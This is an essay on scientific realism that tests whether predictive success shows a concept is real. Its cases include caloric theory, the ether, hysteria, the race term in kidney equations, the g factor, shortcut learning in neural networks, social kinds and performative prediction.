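Laudan adds that theories about real things have often failed. Eighteenth-century chemists had so little success with atomic theory that most gave it up, and the theory that continents move had little success for about thirty years. If a concept doesn't help with prediction, that is therefore weak evidence that it picks out nothing real.

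Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, shows that the argument doesn't need to assume that current science is right about what exists. Successive theories of the same subject contradicted one another about fundamentals, so at most one can be true. Anyone who inferred each theory's truth from its success would usually have been wrong, whichever theory is correct.

Realists can shorten the list by counting fewer theories as successful. In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Psillos counts only novel predictions as real success, because anyone can make a theory fit known facts by writing them into it. A prediction can be novel even if the fact was already known, as long as nobody used the fact to construct the theory. Newton's theory predicted the tides in this way. Psillos also requires a mature science with well-established background beliefs, which excludes the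 humoral theory. But he accepts that caloric and the ether pass both tests.

### Caloric and the speed of sound

Caloric was supposed to be an indestructible fluid whose particles repelled one another. This explained why heat spreads from hot things to cold ones and why gases expand when heated. Boiling water absorbs a lot of heat without getting hotter, which Antoine Lavoisier explained by supposing that some caloric combines with matter and becomes latent, or hidden.

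The theory's most impressive success concerned the speed of sound. Isaac Newton had calculated the speed in air as √(*P*/ρ), where *P* is the pressure and ρ the density. According to *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, Newton's revised figure was 979 feet per second, which he knew from new experiments was too low. The measured value was about 1,142. He tried to explain the difference by assuming that air particles take up part of the distance and that sound crosses them instantly.

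Pierre-Simon Laplace had a better idea. A sound wave compresses air so quickly that heat has no time to escape. He reasoned that the compression squeezes latent caloric out of hiding, which warms the air and makes it push back harder. The corrected speed is

*v* = √(γ*P*/ρ),

where γ, about 1.4 for air, is the ratio of its heat capacity at constant pressure to its heat capacity at constant volume. This multiplies Newton's figure by √1.4, or about 1.18, and gives 1,158 feet per second.

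Experiments on friction led physicists to abandon caloric. In 1798, Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring went on. Supporters of caloric answered that friction released only a negligible part of the caloric in a body. In the 1840s, James Joule showed that a given amount of mechanical work always produces the same amount of heat. Work could therefore create heat, but caloric was supposed to be a fluid that could not be created or destroyed. Physicists still kept Laplace's formula for the speed of sound and the measurements of latent heat.

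Psillos argues that Laplace never needed the caloric fluid. Deriving the formula requires assuming that compression warms the air and that the heat has no time to leave, but not that heat is a substance. Chang (2002) replies in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. Each is right about part of Laplace's reasoning, since the formula doesn't mention a fluid, but the fluid gave him his reason to expect the warming. Cañas thinks the dispute depends on how well each side has interpreted what Lavoisier and the chemist Joseph Black wrote about whether heat is material.

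Our judgment that caloric failed and other concepts survived may also depend partly on which words scientists kept. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what we would say now if physicists had kept the words "caloric" and "ether". Scientists can drop a word while keeping much of the theory, or keep it through a radical change of theory, as they did with "atom" after learning that atoms have parts.

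### A bright spot in a shadow

Fresnel's theory of light assumed an invisible medium, the luminiferous ether. The theory implied that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Laudan considers this as clear a case of empirical success as any.

The spot appears because every point on the disc's edge is the same distance from the centre of the shadow. Waves that pass the edge arrive at the centre in step, so their peaks add together. This explanation requires waves and some geometry, but no particular medium. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Albert Einstein's work of 1905 made the ether unnecessary, but physicists kept using the mathematics of waves.

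Saatsi (2005) develops a form of realism for cases like this, according to which a theory owes its success to properties that different underlying things can have. One such property is having peaks and troughs that add or cancel. Fresnel correctly held that light has this property, although he was wrong about what gives light the property.

### Who can tell which parts are working?

Selective realists accept that past theories contained large errors but hold that scientists kept the parts that made those theories successful. Worrall's structural realism is one version of this view. Philip Kitcher separates working posits, which scientists use to solve problems, from presuppositional posits, which only seem necessary for the solutions to be true. For Psillos, a claim is essential to a prediction if the prediction does not follow without it and no independently motivated claim could replace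 it. Votsis and Schurz, in *A Frame Theoretic Analysis of Two Rival Conceptions of Heat*, treat selective realism as testable because it requires the successor to caloric theory to preserve the claims that made caloric theory successful.

One objection is that a philosopher who knows which parts of a theory survived can always credit those parts with its successful predictions. Psillos answers that scientists distinguished those parts from the rest at the time. He argues that Laplace and others trusted their laws about heat but were much more cautious about the fluid.

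Stanford finds the record less favourable. Lavoisier wrote that it was difficult to conceive of the phenomena of heat without a real, material fluid. James Clerk Maxwell ended his treatise on electricity by insisting that energy must exist in a material medium while it travels between bodies. The biologist August Weismann argued that cells could develop differently only if each type received different hereditary material. We now know that nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genes. If such expert scientists misjudged what their theories required, we may be misjudging what ours require. Stanford therefore demands a test that scientists could have applied in advance.

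He also doubts that trusting only a theory's equations, as Worrall suggests, solves the problem. Under Francis Galton's law of inheritance, a person's two parents together contribute half of the hereditary material, the four grandparents a quarter, and so on through the generations. Geneticists can derive Galton's predictions as averages over a population, but they do not think his fractions describe the structure of inheritance.

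Stanford's examples are strong evidence against trusting scientists' sense of which parts of a theory are indispensable, because being unable to imagine an alternative is a poor reason to think there is none. They are weaker evidence against checking a derivation to see which assumptions it uses. A physicist in 1820 could have worked through the calculation of the bright spot and seen that it used no fact about what the ether was made of. With a neural network, engineers can also alter an internal variable and see which predictions get worse. This shows which parts the network uses now, without hindsight, but not whether those parts match anything real.

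As Chang argues, an idea's survival through a change of theory does not prove that it is true. Astronomers built their models of the planets from circular motions for well over a thousand years. Copernicus kept the circles when he replaced the Earth-centred system with a Sun-centred one, and Kepler later replaced them with ellipses.

### Hysteria

The word "hysteria" comes from the Greek for womb, which ancient doctors blamed for a wide range of complaints in women. By the nineteenth century, neurologists used it for paralyses, fits and losses of feeling that no visible damage explained. The category supported some good predictions. For example, a hysterical loss of feeling might disappear suddenly, and it might cover the hand like a glove, although no single nerve supplies that area.

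At the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, Jean-Martin Charcot described a full hysterical attack as having four phases in a regular order, and doctors there often saw attacks follow it. After Charcot died in 1893, the full attack became rare, and his former pupil Joseph Babinski argued that the doctors had produced many of the symptoms by suggestion. The order was a real regularity at the Salpêtrière but did not hold generally, just as one hospital's testing habits can create patterns in its records that don't appear elsewhere.

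In 1965, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater traced 85 patients whom doctors at a London hospital had diagnosed with hysteria about a decade earlier. Many turned out to have a neurological disease, and he concluded that the diagnosis was a disguise for ignorance. The American Psychiatric Association dropped hysteria from its diagnostic manual in 1980 and divided its symptoms among several disorders.

Slater's conclusion went too far. Stone and colleagues reviewed 27 follow-up studies in 2005 and found that the misdiagnosis rate fell from 29% in the 1950s to 4% from the 1970s onwards. Neurologists still diagnose some of the same symptoms as functional neurological disorder, now relying on positive signs as well as the absence of damage. In one test, a patient who can't push a leg down on request does so involuntarily when raising the other leg against resistance. The selective realist can say that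 these patterns explain why hysteria predicted well and that the supposed role of the womb contributed nothing. But the category covered so many complaints that almost any later diagnosis could count as a surviving part of it.

### A race term in kidney equations

Kidneys filter waste from the blood. Measuring the filtration rate directly takes hours, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when filtration is poor. An equation that many laboratories adopted after 2009 used creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was recorded as Black. Researchers included the term because Black participants in their studies had, on average, higher measured filtration than others with the same creatinine level. Doctors often attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, but the evidence for that was weak.

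The term could affect treatment. In the United States, patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated rate falls to 20 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A patient whose rate was 18 without the term would have a rate of about 20.9 (18 × 1.159) if recorded as Black, and could not start accumulating waiting time until their kidneys got worse.

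In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation that does not use race. Inker and colleagues had fitted this equation and compared its typical errors with those of the old one. In the table, a plus sign means the equation overestimated filtration.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | +3.7 | +0.5 |
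| 2009, with the term simply deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The race term therefore had some predictive value, and removing it changed how the errors were distributed between the two groups. At least 85% of estimates were within 30% of the measured rate in both groups, whichever equation the researchers used. The change also led the American transplant network to require hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equations had delayed. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received corrections averaging about two years.

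Measuring a different substance gave better evidence about the category. Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter, and its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Hsu and colleagues reported in 2021 that equations using cystatin C were about as accurate without race as creatinine equations were with it. Race had been a proxy for something other than filtration that affects creatinine. Nobody has fully identified that factor, since adjusting for body composition reduced the difference between the groups but did not eliminate it. This evidence shows that the multiplier did not describe how kidneys work, but it does not show that race is unreal as a social category.

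Selective realists can use Psillos's requirement of novelty to answer the apparent problem that doctors discarded the race term even though it improved the predictions. Statisticians had chosen the term's value, 1.159, to fit the differences in their data, so its fit to those differences was not a novel success. But training also fits a network's parameters to data, so selective realists cannot credit a learned concept with much until it predicts something beyond that data.

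### One factor without one cause

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly all mental tests. Spearman explained it by a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every test. If each test's remaining influences are independent, and *a*ᵢ is the correlation of test *i* with *g*, then any two tests should correlate by

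*r*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ.

The general intelligence factor, *g*, has considerable predictive value. In a 2007 study of about 70,000 English children, Deary and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between *g* at age 11 and overall examination performance at 16. Researchers still disagree about whether *g* is a single thing that causes the correlations among mental test scores.

Godfrey Thomson showed from 1916 onwards that the pattern can arise without a common cause. Suppose the mind has *N* independent elements, each with variance 1 across people. Test *i* draws a fraction *p* of them at random, test *j* draws a fraction *q* at random, and a person's score on each test is the sum of the elements it draws.

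1. The scores on the two tests have variances *Np* and *Nq*.
2. On average, the tests share *Npq* elements. Only shared elements make the scores vary together, so the expected covariance is *Npq*.
3. Dividing by the square root of the product of the variances gives the expected correlation when *N* is large:

*r*ᵢⱼ = *Npq* / √(*Np* · *Nq*) = √(*pq*).

If the tests draw on proportions *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8 of the elements, their expected correlation is √(*pq*), or about 0.63. A psychologist who assumes a single factor that correlates √*p* (0.71) with the first test and √*q* (0.89) with the second would predict the same value, since the predicted correlation is the product of the two. This holds for every pair in a battery of any size, so a single factor fits the expected correlations perfectly even though the model contains no such cause.

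In Thomson's model, the factor still corresponds to the total of all *N* elements. That total has a correlation of √*p* with a test that draws a fraction *p* of the elements, exactly as the fitted factor does. The psychologist would have found a good summary of a person's elements but might mistake it for a separate thing that acts on every test.

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, in which abilities help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, for instance, and reading improves reasoning. In the simplest version, two abilities settle at

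*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *mx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *mx*₁,

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the levels each would reach alone and *m* is the strength of the help. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ are independent and vary equally, the abilities correlate by 2*m*/(1 + *m*²). With *m* at 0.2, that is about 0.38, although nothing in the model is common to both abilities at the start.

Supporters of a common cause can point out that *g* is consistent across different sets of tests. In a study published in 2004, Johnson and colleagues gave the same adults three sets of tests, and the general factors from the three sets correlated almost perfectly. But Thomson's model predicts this too, since each large set of tests approximates the same total. Genetic results are more favourable to a common cause. De la Fuente and colleagues found in 2021 that a single genetic factor accounted for an average of about 58% of the genetic variation in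 seven cognitive tests. We would expect this if genes affect one cause that all the tests share, but it could also happen if genes affect elements that many tests draw on, or an early ability that helps the others develop.

Interventions could distinguish between these explanations, because raising a common cause should raise all the test scores, especially those that correlate most strongly with *g*. Working memory training mainly improves performance on the practised tasks and similar ones. An extra year of schooling raises intelligence scores by one to five points, but a 2015 study by Ritchie and colleagues suggested that education improves particular skills directly rather than through *g*. These results count against a common cause that training or schooling can easily change, but not against one that is fixed early in life. The pattern that *g* describes is well established, but it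 remains unproven that *g* is a single causal kind.

### Faces, collars and X-rays

In 2016, Wu and Zhang reported that a neural network could distinguish convicted criminals from other men with nearly 90% accuracy. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, about 730 of them convicted. Critics noticed that the two groups' photographs came from different sources, and that in the published examples the non-criminals wore white-collared shirts and seemed to smile slightly. The network may have learned to recognise clothing, expressions or photo sources. None of these would help it identify a criminal among men photographed in the same way, and a conviction also depends on what the police and courts do.

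Networks trained to predict personality from faces have a similar problem. Kachur and colleagues (2020) trained networks on selfies from about 12,000 volunteers and predicted the volunteers' own ratings of their personalities with an average correlation of about 0.24. People choose their pose, grooming and lighting when they take a selfie, and these choices may well reflect personality. The result therefore doesn't show that the shape of a face reflects personality.

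In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify with more than 99.9% accuracy which of the two an image came from, partly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Knowing the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia fairly well without examining the lungs.

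Zech and colleagues scored each network by the chance that it would rank a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from a third site, in Indiana. Ranking the images from the first two hospitals by hospital alone scored 0.861.

These failures show that a prediction can be novel in Psillos's sense without testing whether a concept is real. The engineers had not trained the network on the new images from New York, so its predictions about them were novel. But the new images had the same markers and the same difference in rates of pneumonia as the old ones, so the same shortcut still worked. To test whether a concept is real, a prediction must be about a situation where the suspected shortcut would fail.

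### Signs that a category would last

Most of these categories predicted well at first, so accuracy did not distinguish the parts that lasted from the parts that failed. The table compares them on three other kinds of evidence.

| Category or claim | Novel prediction | Intervention | Change in confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light waves that add or cancel | The bright spot | Blocking part of the light changes the pattern as predicted | Holds without an ether |
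| Air warmed by rapid compression | The corrected speed of sound | Compressing air quickly does warm it | Holds whether or not heat is a fluid |
| Heat as an indestructible fluid | Contributed, according to Chang | Mechanical work creates heat | Not the deciding test |
| Charcot's four phases | None of note | Suggestion could produce the symptoms | Became rare in other settings |
| Race term for creatinine | None; fitted to known differences | No relevant experiment | Little use with cystatin C |
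| Criminality in faces | None of note | Untested | Photographs confounded from the start |
| Hospital markers as signs of pneumonia | Only on images from the same hospitals | Moving a marker leaves the lungs unchanged | Less accurate in Indiana |

Novel predictions were a good sign that a theory had something worth keeping. The caloric and ether theories both made them, and physicists kept large parts of each. But a novel prediction supports a whole set of assumptions, so Laplace could not use one to tell which of his assumptions were wrong. Interventions were better for finding wrong assumptions, since Joule's experiments tested whether heat is indestructible without depending on how well the rest of caloric theory worked.

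For categories that people or programs fit to existing records, the most informative sign of a real kind was that predictions stayed accurate when the confounders changed. Changing hospitals exposed the pneumonia network's shortcut, and changing the blood test exposed what the race term had been standing in for. Scientists can check for this stability before they know which categories will survive, as Stanford demands, but they must first suspect the right confounder. Doctors used race terms in kidney equations for more than twenty years before abandoning them, and the terms improved the fit to creatinine the whole time.

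## Can a category be real and projectible although minds make it?

The evidence against the race term in the kidney equations does not settle whether race is real as a social category. Some things exist because of people but still have causes and effects, and we overlook them if we ask only whether a category is real or merely useful. Money, recessions and permanent residency would not exist without minds. Yet a recession puts people out of work whatever they think of it, and economists can reliably infer its effects. A category like this can mark a kind even though the independence claim is false of it.

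### How agreement creates money

John Searle asked how there can be objective facts about things that exist only because we believe they do. Khalidi explains in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (2015) that Searle answered by distinguishing two senses of "subjective". Money is ontologically subjective, because its existence depends on people's attitudes. But the judgment that a particular piece of paper is a ten-dollar bill is epistemically objective, because its truth doesn't depend on the attitudes of the person making the judgment.

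On Searle's account, people create money by collectively accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". *Realism and Human Kinds* (Thomasson, 2003) gives the example of a rule that any bill from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing counts as money in the United States. Because the rule covers every such bill, a bill that drops from the press into a crack in the floor is money even if nobody ever thinks about it.

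Thomasson argues that if a thing belongs to an institutional kind, such as money, exactly when it meets conditions that the community accepts as sufficient, then the community could not discover that it was wrong about those conditions. Chemists, by contrast, could discover that they were wrong about what makes something gold. Money also could not exist while everyone was ignorant of every condition for being money.

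This protection from error doesn't extend to people's beliefs about how money affects prices, or even to their beliefs about why their institutions exist. A society may think God appointed its king when only its own acceptance keeps him in office. Outsiders have no such protection, so an archaeologist can be completely wrong about which shells an ancient people used as money. A network that identifies banknotes in photographs can be wrong in the same way, unless people agree that whatever it classifies as a banknote counts as one.

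### Recessions that nobody has noticed

Thomasson objects that Searle's account does not cover every social kind. Money requires people to have thoughts about money, but a country can be in a recession even if nobody there has the concept of a recession. A recession requires only that people trade, hire and borrow, and that these activities decline in the right way. Similarly, people can be racist without the concept of racism. Searle later accepted the point about recessions, which he called "systematic fallouts" of institutions such as money.

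Khalidi sorts social kinds by whether people must have attitudes towards the kind for it to exist, and whether they must also have attitudes towards each member. Recessions and racism require neither. Money and war require attitudes towards the kind but not towards every member. For example, historians may conclude that a border conflict was a war although neither side considered it one. Permanent residency requires both, since a government must set up the category and an official must decide that a particular person belongs to it.

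Khalidi argues that recessions and money can be natural kinds because their properties are causally connected. The defining properties of permanent residents go together only because the law groups them. If a legislature required permanent residents to be able to swim 100 metres underwater, residency would predict swimming ability very well, but sociologists would have no reason to study the connection, because the law would have created it. A discovery that most permanent residents live in cities would be different, because the law doesn't require them to. According to Canadian statistics Khalidi cites, virtually all of the 1.8 million immigrants who arrived in the 1990s settled in one of 27 metropolitan areas. He allows that a category created by law may become a natural kind if it acquires causal connections like these.

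A network trained on immigration files could learn both regularities, but its loss would not show which one came from the law. Repealing the swimming requirement would reveal the difference, because new residents would no longer have to be good swimmers but would probably still settle in cities.

Franda, in *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries*, accepts that social kinds exist but argues against the view that kinds such as recessions have natural boundaries independent of our thought. In 2022, early figures showed American output falling for two quarters in a row, which many people treat as the definition of a recession. But the committee that dates American recessions did not declare one, and employment was still growing. The fall in output and the growth in employment were real and did not depend on the committee's opinion, but people had to choose how much weight to give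 each, so the boundary of the kind is partly conventional.

### Which forms of dependence threaten realism?

Mason (2020), in *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, argues that anyone who claims social kinds are unreal because they depend on minds must first identify how they depend on minds, and then show that this dependence makes them unreal.

Some things depend on minds only causally. Chemists created polyethylene, but it would not disappear if everyone stopped thinking. Hansson Wahlberg imagines everyone falling into a permanent coma. Cups and pieces of paper would still exist, but arguably dollar bills and nation states would not. Being a dollar bill depends on minds constitutively, meaning that people's attitudes are part of what makes something a dollar bill.

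Realists often say that dependence on minds threatens a kind's reality only when the dependence is constitutive. Khalidi replies that this would make beliefs and pains unreal, since they consist in states of minds. He compares minds with life. Tigers could not exist without life, but this is no reason to doubt that tigers are real. In *Cognitive Kinds*, he counts a kind as real if it is part of the causal structure of the world, whether or not minds are also part of that structure.

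Chakravartty (2022), in *Natural Kind Realism*, tests whether a kind would exist even if nobody thought it did, which is less strict than requiring that it could exist without minds. A recession passes this test and money, on Searle's account, fails it, although the two categories are about equally useful to an economist.

For someone evaluating a learned concept, it helps to ask who could be wrong about the category.

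| What the category depends on | Example | Who could be wrong about it | Effect on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds, but only as a cause | Polyethylene | Everyone | Leaves its present nature independent of minds |
| Attitudes in general | Recession | Everyone | Defeats the independence claim but not the kind claim |
| Attitudes towards the kind | Money | Outsiders; insiders too, except about the conditions they accept as sufficient | Limits what insiders can discover about membership |
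| Attitudes towards each member | Permanent resident | Anyone except the officials whose decision settles it | Defeats the kind claim unless the category has causal connections beyond its rules |
| The classifier's own opinion | "Suspicious", if it means only that this inspector says so | Everyone except the inspector | Leaves the inspector nothing to discover |

Someone can be wrong about what belongs to a category that minds make, unless their own opinion decides what belongs to it. If a bag is suspicious simply because the inspector says it is, her perfect record is no evidence about the bags. A psychologist could still study her judgments and make mistakes about them, so there is something real to learn about the inspector.

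### Practices that hold a category together

Boyd's account of kinds requires a mechanism that keeps a cluster of properties together. In *The Construction of Human Kinds* (2016), Ron Mallon argues that social practices can do this for categories of people. When everyone knows how their community treats members of a category, and knows that others know it, members face similar pressures and opportunities year after year.

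For example, suppose lenders generally refuse to lend to members of some group. Members stop applying for loans, buy fewer houses and leave less money to their children. Lenders then cite the group's lack of wealth as a reason to refuse them. Membership would predict wealth for generations even if the members had no relevant inborn property in common. Everyone involved might also wrongly believe that members had less wealth because they were naturally bad with money.

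Philosophers disagree about whether race is such a kind. Very few still hold that each race has an inherited essence that explains its members' character and abilities. Kwame Anthony Appiah argued that nothing matches what people have meant by "race", so there are no races. Sally Haslanger holds that races are groups that people mark out by supposed ancestry and bodily features and then treat as superior or inferior. On her view, races are real but would no longer exist if people stopped treating one another in this way.

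Michael Root points out that a man who counts as black in New Orleans might count as white in Brazil. If races depend on social practices, we should expect many inferences based on race to hold in one society and fail in another. This limits how far race is projectible, but it can still support reliable inferences about income or health within a society.

Quayshawn Spencer defends the biological view that the main racial categories used by the American government match divisions in human ancestry. Some of the evidence comes from a 2002 study in which Rosenberg and colleagues analyzed the genes of 1,056 people from 52 populations. When they told a computer program to find five genetic clusters, the clusters largely matched major geographical regions. But differences between these regions accounted for only about 3–5% of the genetic variation, and when they asked for six clusters, the sixth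 consisted mostly of one small population in Pakistan. The clusters are evidence about where people's ancestors lived, not about the character and abilities that racial essences were supposed to explain.

Mallon argued in 2006 that many of these philosophers agree about the underlying facts and disagree mainly about what the word "race" refers to. So even if a network used a race variable to predict income accurately, Appiah, Haslanger and Spencer would still disagree about what, if anything, the variable represented.

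### People who react to their classification

Social practices can also make a category unstable. Ian Hacking described "looping effects", in which people change because of how others classify them. Someone who receives a diagnosis may learn what experts expect of patients with it and begin to behave differently or see their past differently. The experts then revise their outdated generalisations, which may change the patients again. Hacking called such kinds interactive and contrasted them with indifferent kinds such as quarks, which cannot react to what physicists say about them.

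Multiple personality was one of Hacking's main examples. Most patients described in the nineteenth century had two or three personalities. In 1986, the psychiatrist Frank Putnam and colleagues reviewed 100 recent cases and found an average of about 13. Hacking thought that patients had partly learned the symptoms from therapists, books and television. The increase alone doesn't show that he was right, because therapists had also begun to look for more personalities.

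Hacking at first took looping to be a major difference between human kinds and natural kinds. Rachel Cooper argued in 2004 that he had not shown that human kinds can't be natural kinds. Members of other kinds also change when people act on a classification. Doctors identify certain bacteria as harmful and treat them with antibiotics, and the bacteria evolve resistance. Hacking could reply that bacteria don't know how doctors classify them. But awareness is one more way for a classification to affect a kind's members, and it isn't obvious why being affected in this way should stop a kind from being natural.

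Jessica Laimann suggested in *Capricious Kinds* (2020) that the real difficulty with interactive categories is unpredictability. She argues that such a category often combines an underlying condition with a social status, and that scientists who study only the condition will keep meeting behaviour they can't explain. Unpredictability is a more convincing objection than change alone, since a biologist can usually predict that bacteria will become resistant. But it is an objection to people's current understanding of these kinds, and a theory covering both the condition and the status might predict more.

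Looping can also make a classification more accurate. If teachers expect certain pupils to learn little and therefore give them easier work, the pupils may learn less. The teachers' prediction then comes true partly because they acted on it.

### When a prediction produces its own accuracy

A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed probability distribution. They let the distribution, *D*(θ), depend on the parameters θ of the model in use. A model with parameters θ* is performatively stable if

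θ* minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data *z* drawn from *D*(θ*),

where ℓ is the loss. In other words, the model is the best available for the data that its own use produces, so engineers who retrained it on those data would get the same model back.

Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk of default, and the larger payments make some of them default. Among a group of similar borrowers, the default rate is

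*r* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*,

where *p* is the predicted risk. If the bank starts by predicting 0.2, the actual rate is 0.3. The bank retrains its model and predicts 0.3, and the rate rises to 0.35. After another round it reaches 0.375. Each round halves the distance to 0.4, where the prediction and the outcome agree:

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

The bank's prediction is now exactly right, and will stay right if nothing else changes. But if the bank had treated these borrowers as having no risk, only 20% would have defaulted. Its prediction therefore causes half of the defaults.

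Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges in this way if the loss function is suitably smooth and curved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the bank example, raising the predicted risk by one percentage point must change the default rate by less than one point. If it raised the default rate by 1.5 points, retraining would push the predictions away from the balance point.

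A stable prediction doesn't always have the lowest error. Suppose the bank scores each prediction by squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repaid loan as 0. If it predicts 0.4, its average error is 0.24. If it predicts 0, its average error is only 0.20, even though 20% of the borrowers then default. The lower prediction understates the default rate, but it makes individual outcomes less uncertain by changing the borrowers' behaviour. A bank can therefore reduce its error by making people easier to predict, as well as by learning more about them.

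The defaults are real even if the prediction helps to cause them. The bank could also have been wrong, so its opinion does not constitute the default rate in the way that the inspector's opinion made a bag suspicious. But the bank would be wrong to treat the 40% rate as something it had merely discovered about the borrowers.

### Telling discovery from influence

The bank's accuracy can't show whether its prediction had any effect. The table compares the original case with one in which the prediction makes no difference and one in which the bank helps high-risk borrowers avoid default. The last column gives the result if the bank uses a prediction of 0.2 for a randomly chosen group of high-risk borrowers.

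| Default rate | Rate when the bank predicts 0.4 | Rate when it uses 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5*p* | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4, whatever the prediction | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 − 0.5*p* | 0.4 | 0.5 |

As long as the bank predicts 0.4, its records look the same in all three cases, so collecting more of them can't tell the cases apart. The bank can learn whether it found a regularity or helped to produce it only by withholding or varying the prediction. Similarly, if doctors see the network's label for the hospital cluster and order more tests for the patients it flags, those patients' records will contain more of the eight findings. Hiding the label for a random half of patients would show how much of the pattern came from the label.

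In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang examined when such effects can be measured from existing data. The main obstacle is that a model's prediction usually depends entirely on facts about the person. If a model always gives tenants a higher predicted risk than homeowners, the records may not show whether tenants default more because they rent or because the bank charges them more. Random variation in the predictions removes this obstacle. Under suitable assumptions, predictions that fall into separate categories can also remove it, because people on either side of a cut-off may be very similar but receive different treatment.

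Schools in Wisconsin received predictions of which pupils might not graduate. In a 2023 study, Perdomo and colleagues found that the predictions ranked pupils accurately by risk. They estimated that the predictions might have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but could not reliably rule out that they had no benefit.

Economists have used similar comparisons to study American maps from the 1930s. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods by lending risk and treated the presence of Black residents as a sign of high risk. Low-graded neighbourhoods often did badly in later decades, perhaps because the graders had predicted well or because lenders had acted on the grades. In a 2021 study, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder compared areas on either side of the boundaries between grades. They also compared cities with populations just above and below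 40,000, because the agency generally did not map smaller cities. Both comparisons suggested that the maps had reduced home ownership and house values. Fishback and colleagues question how much these maps mattered. They note that the agency had made most of its own loans before drawing them, and that the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, used its own methods to avoid many of the same neighbourhoods.

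## What does a moral concept help to predict?

A lender's grade for a neighbourhood can lower house values whether or not the grade is accurate. Similarly, people's belief that an act is wrong has effects whether or not the act is wrong, because they protest, punish or stay away. It is harder to say whether wrongness itself has effects. If it has none, a concept of wrongness can help a network predict only how people judge and react.

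### Do moral facts explain our judgments?

In 1977, the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that we don't seem to need moral facts to explain moral judgments. He compared a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton," with a person who turns a corner, sees youths setting fire to a cat, and judges at once that this is wrong. The proton helps explain why the physicist saw the trail and so why she made her judgment. To explain the other person's judgment, we need facts about the fire, the cat, and his upbringing and psychology, but we don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat really was wrong.

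Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts pass an ordinary test for explanations, which is that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Two acts cannot differ only in wrongness, so if the act had not been wrong, something else about it would have been different too. The youths might have been burning a stuffed toy, for example, and then the observer would not have condemned them. Sturgeon likewise argued that if Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have done what he did, and we would not believe that he was depraved. This reasoning relies on moral beliefs, but Sturgeon thought that was fair because the physicist also relies on physics to connect the trail to a proton.

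Harman answered that a property could pass this test without causing anything. For example, a kitchen fire might set off an alarm that detects only heat. If there had been no smoke, there would probably have been no fire and the alarm would have stayed silent, but the smoke did not set it off. Similarly, the cat's pain may produce the observer's judgment while wrongness merely accompanies the pain. A naturalist will object that this treats wrongness as separate from the cruelty and the pain, as smoke is separate from heat. The counterfactual cannot settle whether wrongness is separate from them.

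Moral explanations of this kind also concern particular acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that genocide could be wrong even if nobody had ever committed it. A principle with no instances would not show up in anyone's data, so predictive success bears first on particular acts and policies.

### Injustice that nobody has noticed

Moral facts would have a better claim to explain something if they had effects that did not come about through anyone's moral judgment. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, uses David Hume's "sensible knave" as an example of someone who would be interested in such effects. The knave cheats and steals whenever it suits him and has no desire to be just. But he uses the concept of justice to analyse society, and in his calculations he distinguishes institutions that are just from those that people merely regard as just. He considers justice as real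 as wealth or power, and pays attention to it only when that serves his purposes.

The rest of the theory explains why this distinction could be useful to him. Roughly, a social arrangement is right if it would be rational to approve of it with full information and with everyone's interests counted equally. An arrangement that neglects one group's interests creates a potential for unrest, even if everyone, including that group, thinks it is fair. This potential can stay hidden for a long time, because members of the group may not know what they are missing, may live too far apart to organise, or may face overwhelming repression. If a war then weakens the police, we should expect unrest. A knave who sold insurance against riots might predict them better by asking whose interests the law neglects than by asking which laws people call unfair.

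Boyd's account of goodness, published in 1988, makes more specific predictions. He began with things that meet important human needs, including health, friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, artistic expression and recreation. He argued that these goods, in moderation, support one another in a wide range of circumstances. For example, friends can help someone recover from an illness, and a healthy person finds it easier to work with others. Mutual respect, democracy and access to education help sustain this cluster of goods. For Boyd, moral goodness is the cluster and the mechanisms that sustain it, and an act or policy is good to the extent that it promotes them.

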